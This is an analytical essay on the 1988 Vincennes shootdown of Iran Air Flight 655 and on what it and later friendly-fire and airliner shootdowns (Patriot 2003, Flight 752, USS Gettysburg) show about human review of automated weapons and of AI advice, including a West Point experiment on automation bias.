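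### Applying the results to the crew of the Vincennes

In the first trials, the TADMUS researchers saw supporting team members hurt the performance of experienced captains by passing information late or in a nonstandard way. The support teams also varied greatly in quality, which made captains hard to compare. Hutchins and Kowalski therefore recommended replacing the support teams with Navy personnel who worked for the researchers and could be trained to a set standard. The researchers' decision to do this limits what their later work can show about 1988.

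In the experiment with six pairs of officers, stand-ins played the anti-air warfare coordinator, the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator. The worst errors on the Vincennes had begun or gone uncorrected in those positions. The researchers had good reason to control these roles, but this meant they could not observe whether a real tactical information coordinator would report a climbing aircraft as descending.

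A better test of scenario fulfillment would use people in that job. Researchers could warn half of them to expect an F-14 attack and tell the other half to expect a delayed airliner, then show everyone the same climbing aircraft during the same simulated gun battle. If expectation distorts what operators report, the first group should report more false descents. If the cause is only a poor display, or confusion between distance and altitude, both groups should report about the same number.

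The TADMUS trial scenarios varied workload and ambiguity, but every team faced aircraft that might be hostile, so the results cannot isolate the effect of expecting an attack.

Even with a clear result from the better test, an investigator could estimate only the probability that expectation caused the petty officer's error on the Vincennes. Suppose that 4 percent of the operators who expected an attack wrongly reported a descent, compared with 1 percent of the others. Expectation would then account for about three in four of the first group's errors, and the rest would probably have happened anyway.

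## What the case shows about human review of automated weapons

### Two opposed lessons

Writers on military AI have drawn opposite lessons from Flight 655. Some argue that leaving the firing decision to a person guarantees little, because people can reinforce a false cue instead of catching it. Others point out that the people were wrong even though the machine's data were right, which suggests that more automation might have saved the airliner.

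*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) makes the fullest case against relying on human operators. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defense systems and argued that designers have gradually handed so many tasks to computers that operators now have "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Paul Scharre, a defense analyst who wrote *Army of None*, told Breaking Defense that a weapon with a complacent operator has only "the illusion of human judgment".

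Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives a medical example, evidently the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s. The machine stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got into the habit of pressing a key to confirm and carry on, dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator kept restarting it during a real malfunction and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

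Much of the support for the opposite lesson comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Army's Patriot missile crews, who trusted their system too much, with the Navy's Aegis crews, whose training favored human judgment. By their account, Aegis identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the Vincennes crew failed to recognize this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the shootdown as a case of harmful algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a computer's advice in favor of one's own judgment.

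Neither paper concludes that computers should make the decision. The Georgetown paper concludes that a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent every accident, whether an organization leans toward human or automated control. An essay in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that some systems, such as ship defenses that must react faster than people can, work less well with a person involved.

As Crowe noted in the U.S. Department of Defense report, Aegis could not tell an aircraft's type, and the Mode III code did not settle the question. Aegis therefore never identified the plane as an airliner, and the crew had no such identification to reject.

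Algorithm aversion is also a poor description of the false report that the aircraft was descending. Aegis had the correct altitude, but there is no evidence that anyone read it and disbelieved it. The air-warfare adviser, who passed the report to the captain, listened to his colleagues and did not check the altitude.

Whether more automation would have saved the plane depends on the rule the computer followed. Aegis has a mode in which it fires by itself at anything that meets conditions people set in advance. If the Navy had set it to fire at any aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, it would have shot down Flight 655 about a minute sooner than Captain Rogers did. A rule that required a repeated military code or a measured descent before firing would have spared the airliner, but also an F-14 that flew level and sent a civilian code, which is the sort of disguise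 Crowe worried about.

A more modest kind of automation could have helped Rogers while leaving the decision to him. The computers held the track's altitude history, so they could have warned the command row that the aircraft labeled "F-14" was still climbing. Rogers would then have had a source of information besides his crew's spoken reports.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) studied the Vincennes, the Patriot and two other military cases, and argued that senior procurement officials and contractors had already shaped the risk of an accident through their choices about software. He does not deny that operators made mistakes, but he thinks that asking whether the person or the computer was at fault overlooks the people who decided how the two would work together.

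### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

A human reviewer will catch a system's error only if they have independent evidence, look at it, have enough time, and can recognize the error from it. Other people must then act on the reviewer's objection.

These requirements form a chain, so fairly good odds at each step can produce poor odds overall. Suppose each premise holds 90 percent of the time when the ones before it have held. The reviewer would then stop the error in only 59 percent of cases:

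0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If each step works 80 percent of the time, the share of errors stopped falls to 33 percent. To stop 95 percent of errors, each step would have to work about 99 percent of the time. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a review that looks sound at every stage can still fail often.

On the Vincennes, the false descent and the false identification broke the chain in different places.

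| Premise | False report of a descent | False identification as an F-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Yes, the altitude on the read-outs | Some, but nothing that proved it was an airliner |
| Someone looks at it | Apparently not when it mattered | Yes, in a second IFF query and the timetable |
| Enough time | 20 to 30 seconds by Crowe's timing, perhaps none | About four minutes |
| The error is recognizable | Easily, by comparing two altitudes | With difficulty, since a warplane could send the same code |
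| Others act on the objection | Nobody objected | No, the captain only raised a hand |

A clearer altitude display would have helped a reviewer catch the false report that the airliner was descending. It would have helped less with the mistaken identification of the airliner as an F-14. For that problem, the crew needed a rule that someone must answer an objection before the ship fires.

Rear Admiral Less, in Bahrain, could not independently check the ship's report, because all he knew about the aircraft came from the ship asking for his approval. Adding an approver who relies on the requester for information makes a procedure look safer than it is.

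The time available for a decision depended on the ship's location as well as on the crew. Crowe noted that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives operators more time to make considered judgments. The Vincennes lost much of this advantage because it was so close to Bandar Abbas, and no computer could have restored it.

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control, which they want international law to require. Operators should understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's targeting decisions. The identification supervisor did not meet the first condition when he overlooked the position of his range gate. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" understood the situation better than his superiors and questioned the identification, but the ship still fired. Bode and Watts add that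 operators must be able to abort an attack. That would not have helped this officer, who had no authority over the missiles, so the conditions should also include a way to ensure that others take an objection seriously.

### Later shootdowns

People, not the Aegis system, chose Flight 655 as a target, so the case is weak evidence about what human reviewers do when a computer proposes the target. The Patriot is a better test because its software can classify aircraft and missiles and recommend which ones to engage. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, described "automated operations" that a person could override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

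In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query got no reply. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) notes that the inquiry into the Tornado's loss found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

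The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita summarize it, the board found that the operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army preferred to run the Patriot in automatic mode, and critics said the Army's training emphasized rote drills over judgment. But in some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track.

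The Patriot crews therefore made the opposite mistake from the one the Georgetown paper attributes to the Vincennes. They could formally overrule the computer, but they had little reason to doubt it and little practice in doing so. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, later led the effort to make Patriot crews more vigilant (Hawley, 2017). He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

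Iran's shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on 8 January 2020 resembles the Vincennes case more closely. A mobile Tor-M1 unit fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and was expecting a response. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said the air-defense network had repeatedly warned its units that cruise missiles were on the way. According to the official account that Bode and Watts quote, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried to contact his superiors for approval but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

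Expectation and lack of time evidently mattered here too, but this account came from the force that fired, which had an interest in blaming one man.

The head of Iran's civil aviation organization at first called a missile strike scientifically impossible. In July 2020 the organization reported that the crew had not realigned the unit's radar after moving it, which made the airliner's direction appear wrong by 107 degrees. If so, the operator's equipment was also giving him wrong information, and trusting it more would not have saved the plane. The approval step also failed, because the operator could still fire when he could not reach the person who was supposed to review his decision.

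The most recent of these cases also involved an Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired on two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships in the area. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other missed the second jet by one or two plane lengths.

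U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. USS Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defense it was coordinating, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

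The data link that shared aircraft positions had also been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had repeatedly failed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators who had just come on shift did not know about the IFF fault. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as saying the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. People on the ship also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had labeled the two jets "unknown".

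An operator who does not know that his IFF is broken will misread a contact's silence. Suppose a friendly jet fails to answer a working system one time in 20, and an enemy missile never answers. Silence then multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet by 20. If the equipment is broken and nothing can answer, silence is equally likely in both cases and should not change the odds. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warned that IFF might malfunction, but it also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

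The investigators nevertheless thought that watchstanders across the group could have prevented the shootdown, because they "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to do so, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others saw a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. As on the Vincennes, the available evidence did not change what the ship was doing.

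Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the Gettysburg's crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Vincennes's crew, by contrast, would have done better to trust the altitude on their consoles. General advice to trust computers more, or less, would therefore have helped one crew and hurt the other. Both crews needed to know which parts of the system were working and what each part could measure.

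The Navy judged the two captains differently. Fogarty accepted that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. The Gettysburg's investigators measured its captain's decision against all the information available to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command a month later. This stricter standard makes a captain responsible for finding out what information his crew and equipment have. The Navy also treated the problem as partly technical. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident, and officials said the IFF problem had also affected other kinds of ship.

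With newer systems, far fewer people may look at the evidence for each target. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors to help people find targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that before 2026, one Army corps used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. The causes of that year's strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and any role AI played in it, remain disputed, so the strike cannot yet support either lesson.

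### Experiments on people who review AI advice

Experiments can measure how often human review works, which accident reports can't do because they cover only the cases in which it failed. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

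Each participant decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the timed rounds, they gave an answer and then usually received advice, which the experimenters attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

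The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which the participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

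The second and fourth rows differ because they appear to use different totals. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the paper's count of 1,592. The 9.0 percent is therefore probably a share of all those rounds, including the ones in which the advice was right. The 18.2 percent covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, so it is the better guide to how often a reviewer misses an error.

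The third row needs similar caution. The paper treats it as a measure of algorithm aversion and concludes that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But if the total includes every round with AI advice, many of those who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper acknowledges that a person may keep an answer out of confidence rather than distrust of the computer.

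The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. They suggest that military education may explain it, though the study cannot show that it does. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and took it in 2022.

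Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The paper presents this as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A reputation for testing is useful when a reviewer has no other evidence, but these cadets had the picture. They changed their answers about as often when the adviser was an AI (6.5 percent) as when it was a person (6.1 percent), which is relevant to the Vincennes, where the bad advice came from colleagues.

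Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study found that over-reliance on AI varied with knowledge in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate their understanding. A short introductory course might therefore help less than its designers hope, or even do some harm.

A reliable system can also make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer overall. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2 percent of cases. Another is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, and its complacent reviewers catch 20 percent of the errors, leaving uncaught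 errors in 0.8 percent. The second system does better, but nearly all of its safety comes from the machine, and its reviewers would be of little help if it began to fail.

The West Point experiment gave the cadets most of what a reviewer needs: independent evidence, a chance to look at it before hearing any advice, and the power to change the final answer. It mainly tested whether they could recognize an error and stand by their own judgment. On the Vincennes, the adviser heard the reports first and apparently never made his own reading, while the officer who suspected an airliner could not change the decision. Even under the experiment's better conditions, the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12.

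People in the experiment answered before they saw the advice, which may have protected them from following it when it was wrong. Someone who has already committed to an answer has a reason to notice when the advice disagrees. A weapons crew could do the same by having a reviewer record an aircraft's altitude or identification before seeing the computer's, though the experiment did not compare this order with showing the advice first. It also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert.

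### When someone is trying to deceive the reviewer

The misleading IFF code in the Vincennes case was an accident, not spoofing, and it happened to match the code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The wrong advice in the West Point experiment was random. An enemy who wanted a crew to shoot at the wrong aircraft, or to ignore a real attacker, would choose the false cue deliberately.

Such deception could be harder to catch than an accident if it matched what the reviewers expected. This is an inference from how the 1988 error unfolded; these experiments did not test it. People tend to question surprising reports and let expected ones pass. Suppose a crew double-checks 80 percent of surprising reports and 20 percent of expected ones. If accidental errors are split evenly between the two, the crew will check half of them. If a forger always supplies what the crew expects, the crew will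 check only 20 percent of the forged reports.

The check itself would also work less well against forgeries. The Vincennes crew had evidence against an F-14 because nobody had made it match the false code. A second query did not get the Mode II reply again, the aircraft emitted no fighter radar signals, and it kept climbing. A forger could have repeated the code at every query, which would have made the petty officer who tried again more certain of the wrong answer. If a check exposes every accidental error but only half of the forgeries, the crew in this example would catch 50 percent of the accidental errors and 10 percent of the forgeries.

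A forger would still have to make different kinds of evidence agree. Sending a false code is much easier than making an airliner descend, and the ship's radar measured height without relying on anything the aircraft sent. Comparing the transponder's reply with the radar's measurements would therefore protect a crew better than querying the same transponder again. The crew would have to make that comparison even when the reply was exactly what they expected.
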